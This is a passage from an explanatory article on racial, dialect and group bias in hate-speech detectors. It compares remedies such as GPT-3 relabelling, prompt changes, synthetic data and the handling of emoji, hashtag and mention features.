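Finally, the researchers tried to correct the labels by using GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but the classifier classified the rewritten version as harmless, they changed the label. They did this for 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labeled toxic, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and, on average, agreed with 84% of them.

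The table's last column compares how often each model flagged tweets by African American and white authors who reported their own race. The F1 scores are for toxic tweets and are multiplied by 100.

| Training data or method | F1 | False positive rate, AAE | Flag rate, African American ÷ white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 92.3 | 16.8% | 1.74 |
| Dialect helper | 92.3 | 16.1% | 1.67 |
| Random third | 92.2 | 16.7% | 1.60 |
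| Hardest third | 92.6 | 13.7% | 1.84 |
| Relabelled data | 91.6 | 12.7% | 1.53 |

Keeping the hardest third lowered the false positive rate for AAE but increased the ratio between African American and white authors. A random third produced a smaller ratio than either the helper or this filter, so small improvements in the ratio may be due to chance. Filtering can also increase bias. When Ramponi and Tonelli kept the third of the tweets on which the model's confidence fluctuated most, the false positive rate on posts with identity terms rose from 11.0% to 14.7%.

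A helper aimed at swear words had a larger effect, cutting false positives among tweets with swear words from 64.7% to 43.7%, but overall F1 fell from 92.3 to 85.6. Some of that drop may reflect biased test labels, but swear words are also real evidence of abuse.

Relabelling did best on both bias measures, though Zhou and colleagues warn against using their method in practice. GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE in training, and it can generate toxic language itself. Its rewriting of the tweets could also change more than the dialect. In one example, GPT-3 replaced a swear word with "like", so the new label depended partly on removing the profanity. The researchers recommend asking AAE speakers or experts to label the tweets.

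### Remedies for language models

Developers can change a language model's instructions without retraining it. When Wang and colleagues told Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to judge fairly, the gap in false positives between comments about Black and white people narrowed from 7.1 to 4.3 points. But the gap in missed abuse between comments about women and men grew from 3.7 to 5.2 points. None of the methods they tested improved every fairness measure.

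Giving the model a definition of hate speech can also have side effects. Wang and Song added one that explicitly covered sex. Hy4's excess rate of missed hate against women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, but a change this small could be due to chance. The definition didn't mention immigration status, and the excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of the model's explanations mentioned that immigrants were not on the definition's list.

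Extra training examples can help when a dataset has few posts about some groups. Casula and Tonelli, in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, added about 30,000 artificial posts to 1,000 real ones. Randomly replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words in the real posts raised F1 for hate speech from 0.652 to 0.714. The best result with posts written by a language model was 0.709. Random editing also reduced the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest F1, but only from 0.27 to 0.22. These groups were targets of hate, so the study doesn't measure bias against the people who write posts.

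Another approach changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Although it didn't test abuse detection, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that this made models more likely to continue African American English text in the same dialect, with about twice the improvement of the best alternative.

### What to do with the counts

Dropping hand-made counts is the simplest option, and it probably has little effect on the performance of a detector that already processes the full text. If an ablation finds no clear gain from the counts, there is no reason to keep a feature that may widen the gap between groups. A detector without access to the text could lose more performance without the counts, so its developers would need to weigh the gain in recall from keeping them against each group's false positive rate.

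Removing the emoji count as a feature is different from deleting the emoji from the posts. If a comment under a Black footballer's photo consists only of monkey emoji, deleting them leaves an empty message, and no detector can identify the abuse. Kirk and colleagues found that emoji can also stand for the threat or the target in a sentence.

Average scores may not reveal what a detector loses when emoji or similar signals are deleted. *Emojis as Anchors to Detect Arabic Offensive Language and Hate Speech* (2022) reports no significant change in F1 after removing every emoji from the data. If most abusive posts also contain abusive words, a detector can miss nearly all abuse that depends on emoji and still keep its score. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of hate speech in Bangla, found that translating emoji into words worked better than deleting them, especially for implicit hate. In *Battling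 Hateful Content in Indic Languages HASOC '21* (2021), converting emoji to text slightly lowered scores for detecting hate but helped classify its type. The same study got better results without hashtags. Developers should therefore test deletion on posts whose meaning depends on the deleted signal, as well as on the whole dataset.

Replacing mentions with placeholders hides which account a post mentions, but the placeholders can themselves become a sign of hate, as the rank of "[user]" in the Founta data suggests. Removing skin tones while keeping the emoji would stop the detector from treating a dark thumbs-up differently from a light one. However, a dark-toned figure can stand for Black people in a racist post, and removing the tone would hide the target from the detector.

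Some platforms might use the counts only to decide which posts human moderators check first. This is safer than automatic removal if the posts stay online until they are checked, but hiding them does much of the same harm to the people who posted them. Moderators also have limited time, so moving one group's harmless posts up the queue can delay the review of other people's abusive posts. Auditors can measure what share of each group's harmless posts enters the queue at several thresholds. Ghimire built a teaching tool with an adjustable threshold to show how a seemingly neutral cutoff turns biased scores into unequal treatment.

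A model's stated confidence is an unreliable way to choose which posts people should review. Wang and Song found that one model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors. A platform that sent only uncertain cases to moderators would have missed most of these errors.

Correcting the labels is more expensive than the other options, but it addresses a cause of the bias that they leave in place. It can't fix a biased sample. If a hashtag count predicts abuse only because of how researchers searched for posts, it will still do so after experts have corrected every label.

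Ramponi and Tonelli propose that dataset creators publish the tokens most strongly associated with each label, the method used to find those tokens, and the label definitions. Creators could also report the share of posts under each label that contain an emoji, hashtag, mention or link. Developers would then know before training whether a model is likely to use counts of these features as a shortcut.
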